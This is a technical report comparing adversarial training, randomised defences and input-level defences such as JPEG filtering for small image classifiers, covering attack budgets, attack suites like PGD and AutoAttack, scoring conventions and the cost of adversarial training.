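# Adversarial training and randomised defences for small networks, compared with input-level defences

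## Adversarial examples, small networks and where a defence can act

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered slightly so that a machine-learning model gives a wrong answer. The best-studied case is image classification, where a neural network assigns each picture to one class from a fixed list and the alteration is usually too faint for a person to notice. In *A Review of Adversarial Attack and Defense for Classification Methods*, Li, Cheng and colleagues (2021) reproduce two pictures of a bagel that look the same, though a network labels one a bagel and the other a piano. They trace the discovery of adversarial examples to papers from 2013 and 2014, and report the same weakness in most networks in practical use and even in simple statistical models such as logistic regression.

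Researchers have since proposed many defences. Adversarial training feeds the network altered images while it learns. Randomised defences add noise to the network or its input, so an attacker cannot rely on getting the same answer twice. Input-level defences change the image before it reaches the network, for instance by compressing it as a JPEG, without changing the network itself. Many of the best-known experiments used large networks, and their results may not carry over to the small networks that run on phones and cameras.

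### How large a change the attacker may make

Let x be an image, y its correct class and δ the change that the attacker adds. The altered image x + δ is an adversarial example if the network assigns it to a class other than y and δ stays within a fixed budget ε:

‖δ‖ ≤ ε

The bars stand for a norm, which measures the size of δ. Two common norms are ℓ∞ and ℓ2. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single number in the image. The ℓ2 norm is the Euclidean length, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes.

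A colour image has three numbers per pixel, for red, green and blue, each a whole number from 0 to 255. Researchers often divide these by 255 so that they run from 0 to 1, as Zagoruyko and Komodakis (2016) did for one of their datasets in *Wide Residual Networks*. With an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 on that scale, about 0.031, an attacker can change each number by up to 8 of the original steps. A pixel with red at 120, green at 200 and blue at 3 could end up with red anywhere from 112 to 128, green from 192 to 208 and blue from 0 to 11, since no value can fall below zero. The attacker can change every pixel at once. An image from CIFAR-10, a standard set of 60,000 tiny photographs in ten classes, has 32 × 32 pixels and therefore 3,072 numbers, and the attacker chooses a direction for each.

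An ℓ2 budget is shared across the whole image. *Random Noise Defense Against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (Qin, Fan and colleagues, 2021) allowed an ℓ2 budget of 1 on CIFAR-10. Spread evenly, that moves each of the 3,072 numbers by 1/√3072, or between 4 and 5 steps. An attacker could instead use all of it to change one colour value of one pixel from 0 to 255. On ImageNet, a much larger collection of bigger photographs, the ℓ2 budget was 5, or about 3 steps per number when spread evenly over a 224 × 224 picture. The ℓ∞ budget was 0.05 on both datasets, which is nearly 13 steps and well above 8/255.

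The size of such a figure depends on the range of pixel values. In *Preprocessing Failure and Adversarial Detection in Depthwise-Separable Edge Vision Systems*, Mukta, Sanjida and colleagues (2026) use values from −1 to 1, so an ε of 0.05 is only about 6 steps on the 0–255 scale. Norms are also a rough measure of what a person would notice, and Li and colleagues describe attempts to replace them with measures closer to human perception. Norm budgets are still convenient because anyone can check whether an attack stayed within them.

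### What the attacker knows

In a white-box attack, the attacker has the network's weights and can use them to compute a gradient, which shows whether slightly raising each number in the image would increase or reduce the network's error, and how steeply. One backward pass through the network computes this for all 3,072 numbers, and the attacker then only has to change them in the direction that increases the error.

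A transfer attacker, who has no access to the target's weights, trains a substitute network on similar data, makes adversarial examples for it and tries them on the target. This works because networks with similar training data tend to make the same mistakes, even when their designs differ. Mukta and colleagues report 100% success in both directions when they transferred adversarial examples between a small network and a larger one. At their smallest budget, however, the same attack applied directly fooled the two networks on only 90.8% and 94.2% of images, so the 100% presumably counts only images that had already fooled the network they were made for.

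Query attackers work from the target's answers to inputs of their choosing. In the score-based version the answer includes a score for every class, and the attacker tracks the margin f(x), the score of the correct class minus the highest score among the others. Once the margin drops below zero, the attack has succeeded. To find out which way is down, the attacker adds a small step of size μ in some direction u and computes

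(f(x + μu) − f(x)) / μ

Doing this one number at a time, with a query on either side of each, would take 6,144 queries for a single gradient on CIFAR-10 and over 300,000 on a 224 × 224 photograph. Qin and colleagues capped their attackers at 10,000 queries. To stay within such limits, practical attacks try random directions that change many numbers at once. The gradient estimate depends on the difference between two nearly equal outputs, which a little noise can hide.

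An attacker who sees only the predicted class cannot measure the margin by which it won. One approach is to start from a picture that the network already misclassifies and move it towards the original in small steps, keeping it misclassified.

Which of these attackers matters depends on where the network runs. Qin and colleagues argue that companies hide their models and training data, which makes queries the main threat. They set transfer attacks aside because a substitute normally needs the target's own training set, but Li and colleagues describe a successful transfer attack whose substitute learned from a small amount of data and the labels that the target returned. Qin and colleagues' argument also suits an online service better than a phone or camera, whose owner has the network on the device and becomes a white-box attacker if they manage to extract the file. White-box results therefore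 deserve particular weight for small networks.

An attacker can know the network without knowing about the defence. In Mukta and colleagues' experiments, the attacker had the weights but did not know that a filter would process the image afterwards. When an attacker knows about the defence and plans for it, the attack is called adaptive.

### Which networks count as small

The usual measure of a network's size is its number of parameters, the values that training adjusts. In this report, a "small network" is an image classifier with up to about 12 million parameters. This limit is a convention, chosen so that ResNet-18 falls just within it.

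ResNets are networks with shortcuts that carry a layer's input past the next few layers. In *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2015) built a 20-layer version for CIFAR-10 with 0.27 million parameters. *DRESS* (2022) reports that this network's weights take up about 1.09 megabytes, consistent with four bytes per parameter, and that it performs 41 million operations per image. In *MobileNetV2*, Sandler, Howard and colleagues (2018) at Google describe the network of that name, which they designed for phones. In *EfficientNet*, Tan and Le (2019) found EfficientNetB0 through an automated search that rewarded both accuracy and low computation.

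| Network | Parameters | Storage at 4 bytes each | Source of the count |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20 | 0.27 million | 1.1 MB | He and colleagues |
| MobileNetV2 | 3.4 million | 14 MB | Sandler and colleagues |
| EfficientNetB0 | 5.3 million | 21 MB | Tan and Le |
| ResNet-18 | 11.7 million | 47 MB | Zagoruyko and Komodakis |
| ResNet-50 (not small) | 25.6 million | 102 MB | Zagoruyko and Komodakis |
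| WideResNet-28-10 (not small) | 36.5 million | 146 MB | Zagoruyko and Komodakis |

Parameter counts vary a little with the task. EfficientNetB0 shrinks to about 4 million parameters on CIFAR-10 because its last layer covers 10 classes instead of 1,000. *Efficient ResNets* (Thakur, Chauhan and Gupta, 2023) reports just over 11 million for ResNet-18 on the same dataset.

Devices use small networks to save storage, the reason Thakur and colleagues stress, and to reduce computation. ResNet-50 needs 4.1 billion operations per image, against 0.39 billion for EfficientNetB0. MobileNetV2 classifies an image in 75 milliseconds on a single core of a Google Pixel 1, a phone from 2016. It splits each convolution, the main filtering step in these networks, into two steps that need less computation, first filtering each channel of the image separately and then mixing the channels. Sandler and colleagues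 estimate that this reduces computation by a factor of eight to nine. In 2026, Mukta and colleagues still described MobileNetV2 and EfficientNetB0 as the usual choices for on-device tasks such as surveillance and biometric access control.

Small networks are only a little less accurate on clean images, if at all. ResNet-20 misclassifies 8.75% of the CIFAR-10 test images, while WideResNet-28-10, which has 135 times as many parameters, misclassifies about 4%. On ImageNet, the smaller EfficientNetB0 is more accurate than ResNet-50, at 77.1% compared with 76.0%. These figures do not show how well a small network performs under attack.

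### Adversarial training as a min-max problem

Ordinary training looks for weights θ that make the loss L, a measure of the network's error, small on the training images. Adversarial training looks for weights that make it small on the worst permitted version of each image:

min over θ of the average, over all training pairs (x, y), of [ max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

In the formula's inner maximum, the attacker finds the change within the budget that raises the loss most, with the weights held fixed. The trainer then adjusts the weights to make that worst-case loss as small as possible, which is the outer minimum. Li and colleagues credit this formulation to Aleksander Madry and colleagues, who published it in 2018.

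Training alternates between the two problems. For each batch of images, the training program nudges every pixel value in the direction that raises the loss, pulls back any value that has left the budget, and repeats this several times. It then updates the weights on the altered images, with their correct labels, as if they were ordinary training data. Because the weights have changed, the program has to make new adversarial examples for the next batch. Ten rounds of nudging add ten forward and backward passes to the one that ordinary training needs. This extra computation happens only during training, so the finished network is no larger or slower on the phone than one with ordinary training.

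The inner maximisation searches for a high loss but is not guaranteed to find the highest one, so a network that resists the attack used in training may still fail against a stronger one. Adversarial training has nonetheless held up well. Li and colleagues cite a 2018 study by Anish Athalye and colleagues in which it withstood strong attacks that defeated many other defences. A small network may struggle with adversarial training because it has few parameters and must correctly classify a whole neighbourhood of images around each training image, rather than only the training image itself.

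### Where a defence can act

A classifier in use is a short chain. The image x may pass through some transformation t, the network f with weights θ turns the result into scores, and a last step g decides what the user receives:

answer = g(f_θ(t(x)))

Li and colleagues sort defences by technique, into adversarial training, randomness, projection and detection. Sorting them by where they act in the processing chain is more useful to someone with a finished network on a device, because it shows what each defence would require them to change.

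| Place | Defences that act there | What a finished network needs |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Adversarial training; adversarial distillation, in which a small network learns from a larger robust one; fine-tuning on noisy images | New training, in full or in part |
| Weights and activations (the values passed between layers) | Noise in the layers; random pruning; weights drawn from a probability distribution | Usually new training with the randomness switched on |
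| Input | JPEG compression, blurring, coarser colours, random resizing, random noise; projection, which swaps the picture for a similar one from a generative model | No retraining, though projection needs a second model |
| Output scores | Rounding or disturbing the scores; returning the label alone; refusing suspicious inputs | No retraining |

Some methods belong to more than one row. Random Self-Ensemble (RSE) adds Gaussian noise to the input and the activations. Parametric Noise Injection (PNI) combines adversarial training with noise on the input or weights of each layer. Randomised smoothing classifies many noisy copies of one picture and takes a vote, so it acts on both input and output. Each copy adds to the running time, which is a problem on a slow device. Detection can also use the history of queries, since an attacker's queries resemble one another. Qin and colleagues object that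 an attacker can spread the queries over a long period, which would force the defender to store and search a very long record.

Where a defence acts also limits which attackers it can hinder. Rounding the output scores gives a score-based attacker less information, but as long as the winning class stays the same, every picture that fooled the network before still fools it. White-box and transfer attackers do not need the scores. Adversarial training moves the network's boundaries between classes, so it can in principle help against all four kinds of attacker.

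RND-AT acts in two of these places. Its input half, Random Noise Defense (RND), draws fresh Gaussian noise v for every picture x and returns the network's answer to x + νv, where ν sets the strength of the noise. RND-AT applies RND to a network that has already gone through adversarial training. The noise plays no part in training, whereas PNI trains with its noise in place. Qin and colleagues took two adversarially trained models that others had published and added the noise at inference. Anyone with an adversarially trained small network could easily do the same, but their evidence comes from a WideResNet-28 and a ResNet-50, and even the ResNet-50 has more than twice the parameters of the largest network that counts as small here.

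## Fixing the attacks and the score before testing a defence

A tester comparing RND-AT with a JPEG filter has to run the same attacks on both. An attack suite is a list of those attacks, with all their budgets and settings, that stays the same for every defence. The tester should fix the suite first, because an attack can fail even when an adversarial example exists. Strictly, robust accuracy is the share of all test images that the network classifies correctly whatever permitted change the attacker makes. Djilani, Ghamizi and Cordy (2024), in *RobustBlack*, point out that computing this share exactly is intractable in general. Testers therefore report the share that the network still classifies correctly under the attacks they ran. This share is an upper bound on robust accuracy, and weak attacks make the bound loose. If an image counts as robust only when the network classifies it correctly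 under every attack in the suite, adding an attack can lower the score but cannot raise it.

### Attacks that follow the gradient

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) takes a single step:

x_adv = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x, y))

Here ∇ₓL is the gradient of the loss with respect to the image, and the sign function keeps only its direction, up or down, for each number. FGSM changes all 3,072 numbers of a CIFAR-10 image by the full budget in one step. It needs only one backward pass, but it relies on the loss rising in a straight line from the original image to the edge of the budget. If the loss curves, the step can miss the highest loss within the budget.

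Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes smaller steps of size α and computes a new gradient after each:

xₜ₊₁ = Proj(xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓL(θ, xₜ, y)))

Adversarial training uses this loop to make its examples, and Proj moves pixel values back within the budget. With ε = 8/255 and α = 2/255, a pixel value can reach the edge of the budget in four steps, and later steps can reverse its direction if the gradient changes sign. Testers usually run the attack from several random starting points within the budget and count it as successful if the network misclassifies the image in any run.

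Increasing the number of PGD steps helps show whether the attack has run for long enough. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) reports this test on a randomised CIFAR-10 network, with five restarts and an ℓ2 budget of 0.5. Accuracy fell from 82.32% at 10 steps to 82.11% at 100, and the paper takes the steady fall as consistent with informative gradients. But a drop of 0.21 percentage points over ten times as many steps is close to flat, and the curve could look much the same under gradient masking, where a network appears robust only because poor gradients keep the attack from finding adversarial examples.

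One way to check an attack is to run it on a network that is certain to have adversarial examples. *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (2024) describes how to build one. The tester gives the trained network a new final layer and trains that layer so that every image has a close neighbour with a different class. An adequate attack should then succeed on every image. The attack from the defence's original evaluation passed this test only 60% of the time.

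Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner published an attack in 2017 that looks for the smallest change that fools the network, instead of working within a fixed budget. In its untargeted form, where any wrong class will do, it minimises

‖δ‖₂² + c · max(Z_y(x + δ) − max over j ≠ y of Z_j(x + δ), −κ)

The Z values are the logits, the raw class scores before the network turns them into probabilities. The term after c is the logit margin, which stops falling once a wrong class leads by κ. The attack tries several values of c to find the best balance between a small change and a wrong answer. In a suite with a fixed budget, the tester counts a success only if the final δ is no larger than ε. The attack is slow, but using logits helps against very confident networks, where the usual loss is so flat that its gradient can round to zero. Some researchers put the same margin into PGD and call the result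 "CW", so testers should report which version they used.

AutoAttack, which Francesco Croce and Matthias Hein published in 2020, combines four attacks and needs no tuning for each network. Its standard version runs them in this order:

1. APGD-CE is PGD on the usual cross-entropy loss, with a step size that shrinks when progress stalls.
2. APGD-T is the same search aimed at one wrong class after another. It divides the margin by the gap between the highest logit and the average of the third- and fourth-highest, so multiplying all the logits by a constant has no effect.
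3. FAB-T searches for the nearest point on the boundary between two classes, and so for a small change.
4. Square works from the network's scores alone, with up to 5,000 queries per image.

Once one attack makes the network misclassify an image, the remaining attacks are not run on that image. The score is the share of images that the network classifies correctly under all four attacks. Square doesn't use gradients, and it is included partly for networks whose gradients misdirect the other three.

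### Attacks that work without the weights

A transfer attack needs a substitute network, and the choice of substitute can change the result more than the choice of attack. Djilani and colleagues attacked Swin-L, a large adversarially trained network, with a transfer method called GHOST. It fooled Swin-L on 0.53% of images with an ordinarily trained substitute and on 8.16% with a robust one. Against an ordinary ResNet-50, the ordinary substitute worked better, with 49.36% of images fooling the network compared with 17.95% for the robust substitute. A suite that compares adversarially trained networks with filters on ordinary networks therefore needs both kinds of substitute.

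Among query attacks, natural evolution strategies (NES) estimate the gradient of the margin f from n random directions u₁, …, uₙ:

g = (1/n) · Σᵢ [(f(x + μuᵢ) − f(x)) / μ] · uᵢ

The attacker weights each direction by the change in margin it produced, so the directions that changed the margin most dominate the sum. The attacker then takes a PGD step that lowers the margin. Bandit needs fewer queries because it assumes that the gradient changes little from one step to the next and that neighbouring pixels have similar gradients. It can therefore start from its previous estimate and treat each block of pixels as a unit.

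Random search needs no gradient estimate. The attacker proposes a change and keeps it only if the margin falls. SignHunter starts by guessing plus or minus for every number, then flips the signs in ever smaller blocks and keeps the flips that help. Square picks a square patch at a random position and pushes its colour values to the edge of the budget, using smaller patches as the attack goes on. Papers differ on which family SignHunter belongs to. Qin and colleagues list it as a search method, while *BlackboxBench* (Zheng, Yan and colleagues, 2023) places it under gradient estimation because it estimates the gradient's signs.

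All four attacks work well on an undefended small network. In *Random Logit Scaling*, Dashtbani, Dousti Gandomani and Sadeghzadeh (2026) ran them on a ResNet-18 for CIFAR-10 with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.05. NES succeeded on 99.48% of images, averaging 347 queries. The other three succeeded on every image, averaging 213 queries for Bandit and SignHunter and 115 for Square.

Square is the usual choice when a tester runs only one query attack. Fu, Guo and Luo (2026) used it alone in *Dashed Line Defense* because, they said, BlackboxBench had identified it as the strongest score-based attack. In BlackboxBench, Zheng and colleagues rank Square first only among random-search attacks, and their overall winner is MCG, which combines queries with a substitute network. Square is still a sensible minimum for testing against an attacker who has no substitute network, but it cannot replace a suite of attacks.

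Score-based attacks alone cannot test a defence that alters only the scores, such as those of Fu and colleagues and Dashtbani and colleagues. Testing such a defence also requires a label-only attack. Zheng and colleagues found CISA the most effective of the label-only attacks they tested.

### Settings that change the result

An attack suite should specify the norm and budget, the scale of the pixel values, the step size, the number of steps and restarts, the query limit, and the number of images and how the tester chose them. It should also specify whether the attacker wants any wrong answer or a specific wrong one, which is harder to get. Published suites differ on several of these points.

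| Suite | Budget | Query limit | Images | Main score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qin and colleagues | ℓ∞ 0.05; ℓ2 1 or 5 | 10,000 | All 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images; 1,000 from ImageNet | Attack failure rate |
| Dashtbani and colleagues, main tests | ℓ∞ 0.05 | 10,000 | 1,000 from each dataset | Attack success rate |
| Fu and colleagues | ℓ∞ 0.05; ℓ2 10 | 2,500 for ℓ∞; 1,500 for ℓ2 | 1,000 ImageNet images that the undefended network gets right | Accuracy under attack |
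| Djilani and colleagues | ℓ∞ 4/255 | Differs by attack | 5,000 from ImageNet | Attack success rate |

The budget of 0.05 is more than three times 4/255, so success rates from these suites cannot be compared with each other. The query limit also affects the success rate. Dashtbani and colleagues ran Square in two experiments on the same ResNet-18, defended by the same weak input noise. It succeeded on 89.84% of images with a limit of 10,000 queries and on 56.76% with a limit of 1,000. The two experiments used different samples of images, but that is unlikely to explain a gap of 33 points.

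Average query counts can mislead because they usually cover only the successful attacks. When Dashtbani and colleagues multiplied the logits by a random factor, Bandit's success rate on ResNet-18 fell from 100% to 1.56%, and its average query count fell from 213 to 4.4. The average fell because the few attacks that still succeeded did so almost at once, not because the defence made Bandit faster.

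### When the defence is random or has no gradient

Fresh noise on every input gives the attacker a different gradient each time. Expectation over Transformation (EOT) deals with this by averaging over k draws of the defence, t₁ to tₖ, before each step:

g = (1/k) · Σᵢ ∇ₓL(θ, tᵢ(x), y)

The random error in this average shrinks with the square root of k, so 100 draws reduce it to a tenth. A query attacker likewise sends each candidate k times and averages the scores. Without averaging, Square can get stuck because a lucky draw makes a poor candidate look excellent, and the attack then rejects better candidates whose draws were typical. In *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, averaging smoothed a loss surface full of spikes, and the attack then broke the defence.

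Averaging uses extra queries, so the suite must specify whether they count against the attacker's limit. With a fixed limit of 10,000 queries, an attacker who averages ten draws per candidate can try only a tenth as many candidates. Qin and colleagues tested both this limit and one that grows with the number of draws, k, reaching 100,000 queries for ten draws. Dashtbani and colleagues fixed the number of steps at 1,000, so ten draws took 10,000 queries. The fixed limit suits a service that restricts each user's queries. The growing limit is a better test when the attacker holds the phone and can query it without restriction.

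Defences that round numbers, such as JPEG compression, cause a different problem. A tiny change to the input usually leaves the rounded value the same, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere and gives PGD no direction to step in. Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA) solves this by replacing the compression with a similar smooth function in the backward pass. In the forward pass, the attacker still compresses the image as the defence would and computes the loss on the result. The simplest replacement treats the image as if JPEG had left it unchanged, which is roughly true because a compressed picture looks much like the original. A transformation that alters the picture more needs a closer imitation, such as a small network trained to copy it. If the compression quality also varies at random, the attacker needs BPDA for the rounding and EOT for the randomness.

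The standard version of AutoAttack uses neither method, and its score for a random network can be too high or too low. Its gradient attacks compute each gradient from a single draw, so noise may register as a lack of progress, which makes the network look too robust. It also queries the network thousands of times, mostly during Square, and counts the image as lost after one chance error, which makes the network look too weak. AutoAttack's separate version for random networks averages 20 draws per gradient by default, but it keeps only two APGD attacks and drops FAB and Square.

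A tester who uses it therefore has to add black-box attacks separately. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* adds Square and adversarial examples transferred from a ResNet-50. A white-box attacker knows more than a transfer attacker and should do at least as well, so a transfer attack that does better suggests gradient masking. The paper does not treat its AutoAttack result as a worst case, because its transfer results suggested that stronger adaptive attacks could lower the accuracy further.

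### Converting between scores

Robust accuracy is measured over all test images, including those the network gets wrong without an attack. The attack failure rate is the share of attacked images for which the attack finds no adversarial example within its budget, and testers normally attack only images the network gets right. The attack success rate is 100% minus the failure rate. Studies of filters sometimes report a recovery rate instead, which is the share of images the filter restores to the correct class, out of those that had already fooled the undefended network.

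An invented example shows how much these can differ. Suppose an undefended network classifies 900 of 1,000 test images correctly. A PGD attack fools it on 800 of those and fails on the other 100. When the tester passes the attacked images through a filter, the network classifies 480 of the 800 correctly again, but it now misclassifies 10 of the 100 that the attack had failed on. With the filter on, the network classifies 850 of the original images correctly. The tester then runs the whole suite of attacks against the network and filter together, and 255 images are still classified correctly under every attack.

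| Score in the invented example | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy with the filter | 850 / 1,000 | 85.0% |
| Recovery rate | 480 / 800 | 60.0% |
| Accuracy when the attack ignored the filter | (480 + 90) / 1,000 | 57.0% |
| Attack failure rate against network and filter | 255 / 850 | 30.0% |
| Robust accuracy against network and filter | 255 / 1,000 | 25.5% |

If the attack covers exactly the images that the defended network gets right, then

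robust accuracy = clean accuracy with the defence on × attack failure rate

which gives 0.85 × 0.30 = 0.255 here. No such formula leads from the recovery rate to the robust accuracy of 25.5%. The recovery rate comes from images that the attacker made without regard to the filter, so the tester has to run a new attack.

Testing on a sample of images adds some uncertainty to the score. For a share p of n images, an approximate 95% confidence interval is p ± 1.96 · √(p(1 − p)/n). In the example, it runs from 22.8% to 28.2%. If another defence were tested on a separate sample of 1,000 images, the two scores would have to differ by almost 4 points for the difference to be statistically significant. Testing both defences on the same images gives a more precise comparison, because the tester can focus on the images where the outcomes differ. The interval accounts for the choice of images but not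 for a weak attack, which can make the score wrong by far more.

Published figures need the same conversion. Djilani and colleagues list an adversarially trained ResNet-18 for ImageNet with a robust accuracy of 25.32% and an AutoAttack success rate of 50.53%. Subtracting the success rate from 100% gives 49.47%, nearly twice the robust accuracy. The two published figures agree if the success rate covers only images that the network classified correctly before the attack, and if those were about 51% of the total. As they note, the subtraction works only for a network with perfect clean accuracy.

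Fu and colleagues use another base, the images that the undefended network classifies correctly, so their undefended networks all start at 100%. Random input noise lowered a WideResNet-50's accuracy on these images to 97.4% or 95.8%, depending on the strength of the noise, before any attack. Qin and colleagues describe a 23.1-point gain for RND-AT as robust accuracy in their introduction, but the table behind it reports attack failure rates.

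### When a random network counts as fooled

A network with random noise sometimes gets an unaltered picture wrong by chance. Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators*, consider an attacker who sends the same picture repeatedly and needs only one wrong answer. If the network is right with probability p on each try, and the tries are independent, it is right on all N tries with probability pᴺ. A network that is right 99.9% of the time has a 37% chance of being right on all 1,000 tries. For 10,000 tries, the usual query limit, the chance is about 1 in 22,000. An attack that stops at the first wrong answer would be counted as successful on nearly every such picture, even if its changes to the picture had no effect.

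Qin and colleagues and Fu and colleagues both count an attack as successful once the margin falls below zero. If this rule is applied literally to a randomised network, a single lucky draw can end the attack. The rule is right when one error is enough, as when an attacker can keep trying in front of a camera-controlled door. But it makes the defence look weaker than it is if the attacker must submit a finished picture that the network will classify only once, with new noise. The tester should then send the final picture perhaps 100 times and report how often the network misclassifies it.

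The choice of scoring rule can change a result greatly. Suppose the filter in the invented example were random, and 200 of the 595 images it lost fooled the network in only 5 of 100 fresh draws. Robust accuracy would still be 25.5% if one wrong draw counted as a failure, but 45.5% if most draws had to be wrong. A report on a random defence should give both figures and the number of draws.

Lucas and colleagues also recommend testing a version of the defence with a fixed random seed, so that it adds the same noise every time. This version is easier to attack properly, and repeating an attack on it does not help the attacker. They compared the fixed and random versions of randomised smoothing on CIFAR-10, using 100,000 noisy copies of each test image. As the attacker made more attempts, the random version's accuracy fell below the fixed version's, even when each answer was a vote over 100 noisy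 copies.

They conclude that robustness in the defences they studied comes from something other than randomness. Their results for DiffPure, which adds noise to an image and then removes it with a generative model, support this less clearly. DiffPure kept 88% robust accuracy with fresh noise, 83% when it alternated between two fixed noise patterns and 67% with one. Most of the robustness survived without randomness, but the 21-point drop could mean either that fresh noise improves robustness or that the attack handled it badly. A tester who sees such a gap should increase the number of EOT draws before crediting it to the defence.

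### What the benchmarks standardise

RobustBench, a public leaderboard that Croce and colleagues launched in 2020, fixes the most before testing. Its main rankings use the standard AutoAttack, with ℓ∞ budgets of 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and 4/255 on ImageNet. To keep that attack meaningful, its rules exclude networks that give random answers, have gradients that are mostly zero or run an optimisation loop for each input. This excludes RND-AT because its answers are random, and a JPEG filter because its gradients are mostly zero. RobustBench can therefore rank the adversarially trained network inside RND-AT, but not the full defence or the input-level defences it is compared with.

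BlackboxBench standardises attacks more than defences. Zheng and colleagues put 29 query attacks and 30 transfer attacks into common code and ran them under both ℓ2 and ℓ∞ budgets, with and without a target class. For query attacks, they reported the success rate and the mean and median number of queries. They tested these attacks on all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images but only 1,000 ImageNet images, one per class, and found that samples of this kind represent the larger set well enough. The code includes defences that act at inference as well as during training, but the benchmark's main purpose is to rank attacks, and the paper's overview concentrates on a ResNet-50.

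RobustBlack applies RobustBench's ImageNet budget and image selection to black-box attacks. Its nine defended networks include a small one, a ResNet-18 with 11.69 million parameters. AutoAttack fooled that network on 50.53% of images and Square on 20.58%, but none of the ten transfer attacks, which all used ordinary substitutes, exceeded 2.3%. If those transfer attacks had been the only test, the network would have seemed almost immune. Djilani and colleagues tested only defences built into the network through training or design, so they have no result for the same ResNet-18 with input noise or an input filter.

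## Adversarially training a small network directly

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, used PGD as the attack in adversarial training, and most later recipes for small networks are variations on theirs.

### The training loop and its cost

For CIFAR-10 with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, a typical program repeats these steps:

1. Take a batch of 128 training images and randomly crop and flip them.
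2. Add a random change of up to 8/255 to every number in each image.
3. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the image, and move every number by 2/255 in the direction that raises the loss.
4. Pull back any number that is now more than 8/255 from its original value or outside the valid range.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until the attack has taken ten steps.
6. Give the attacked images to the network with their correct labels, and update the weights to reduce the loss.

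Mądry and colleagues used seven attack steps of this size, but ten is now more common. *Mitigating Error Amplification in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) gives a typical schedule for a ResNet-18: 110 passes through the training set (epochs), with a learning rate of 0.1 that is divided by ten at epochs 100 and 105. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, so this schedule requires about 43,000 updates, and a ten-step attack would add about 430,000 attack steps.

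Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, put the compute for ten-step training at nine times that of ordinary training. The multiple is less than the eleven given by a simple count of passes, because an attack step takes less compute than a weight update. The backward pass of an update takes about twice as much compute as the forward pass, because it computes gradients for the weights as well as for the values passed between layers. An attack step doesn't need the weight gradients, so it takes about two-thirds as much compute as an update. Ten attack steps and one update then take about as much compute as 7.7 ordinary updates. A loss that also uses the clean image, such as TRADES below, brings the total close to nine.

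The loop works only if PGD finds changes that are nearly as bad as the worst permitted one. To check this, Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images. The attacks ended far apart, but with very similar losses and no extreme outliers. This suggests that other gradient attacks are unlikely to do much better, although a few isolated points could still have a much higher loss.

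The loop also relies on each update on the attacked images reducing the worst-case loss. Danskin's theorem guarantees this for smooth losses when the attack finds the exact maximum. Neither condition holds here, but the loss on attacked training images still fell steadily in their experiments.

Adversarial training can itself cause gradient masking. The first version of *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* reported that a network adversarially trained on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, also resisted large ℓ2 changes, which were not used in its training. The revised version corrected this after a label-only attack showed that the network was much less robust than it had appeared under PGD. The network had learned to round its input pixels towards black or white, which probably hid the gradient.

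### Why capacity matters

A robust network needs more complicated boundaries between classes because it has to classify the whole neighbourhood of each image correctly. Mądry and colleagues tested the effect of network size on MNIST, starting with two filters in the first layer and four in the second, then repeatedly doubling the network's size. The smallest networks learned to classify digits with ordinary training, but with PGD training they gave the same answer for every image. No attack can change that answer, and a network that always gives it has a lower loss than one that is often confidently wrong.

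One study on CIFAR-10 compared a ResNet about as wide as ResNet-20 with a version ten times wider, which has roughly a hundred times as many weights. Attacks could change each pixel value by at most 8 on the 0–255 scale.

| Training | Network | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under FGSM | Accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Narrow | 92.7% | 27.5% | 0.8% |
| Ordinary | Wide | 95.2% | 32.7% | 3.5% |
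| On FGSM examples | Narrow | 87.4% | 90.9% | 0.0% |
| On FGSM examples | Wide | 90.3% | 95.1% | 0.0% |
| On PGD examples | Narrow | 79.4% | 51.7% | 43.7% |
| On PGD examples | Wide | 87.3% | 56.1% | 45.8% |

PGD training lowered the narrow network's clean accuracy by 13.3 points and the wide network's by 7.9. Under PGD attack, the wide network was only 2.1 points more accurate than the narrow one. Its loss on attacked training images had fallen to 0.02, compared with 1.11 for the narrow network, so it had almost memorised the training set, including the attacked images. The narrow network was too small to fit the training images, while the wide one probably needed more data.

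Bartoldson and colleagues studied size and data together. They trained WideResNets with 6 million to 316 million parameters on up to 100 million synthetic images, which generative models had produced in the style of CIFAR-10. For images of a given quality, they fitted the loss with this formula:

loss = A/N^α + B/D^β + E

N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training images, and the other symbols are constants fitted to the results. The first term shrinks as the network grows, and the second shrinks as the training set grows. E stays the same regardless of either size. With good synthetic images, the most efficient way to use more computation was to increase N and D at about the same rate.

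By this measure, the previous record-holder was too large for its training set. It had 267 million parameters and an AutoAttack accuracy of 70.69%. A network of 79 million parameters reached 71.59% with the same training computation but more images. The formula also predicts that a network half the most efficient size can reach the same loss with only about 10% more computation. But more data cannot make up for every reduction in size, because the term A/N^α does not depend on the number of images.

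The formula predicts that accuracy under attack will level off near 90%, even with perfect synthetic data. In a small study, three members of the research team classified the 2,629 attacked images that had fooled their best network. Assuming they would also have recognised every image the network got right, their average accuracy was about 90%. The team judged 727 of the 2,629 images invalid because the attack had made the original class unrecognisable or made the image look like another class. Even a perfect classifier would therefore probably score below 100% at 8/255.

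### The TRADES loss

The basic loop trains only on attacked images and never directly rewards a correct answer on a clean one. TRADES, which Hongyang Zhang and colleagues published in 2019, has a separate term for each goal:

CE(p(x), y) + β · max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of KL(p(x) ‖ p(x + δ))

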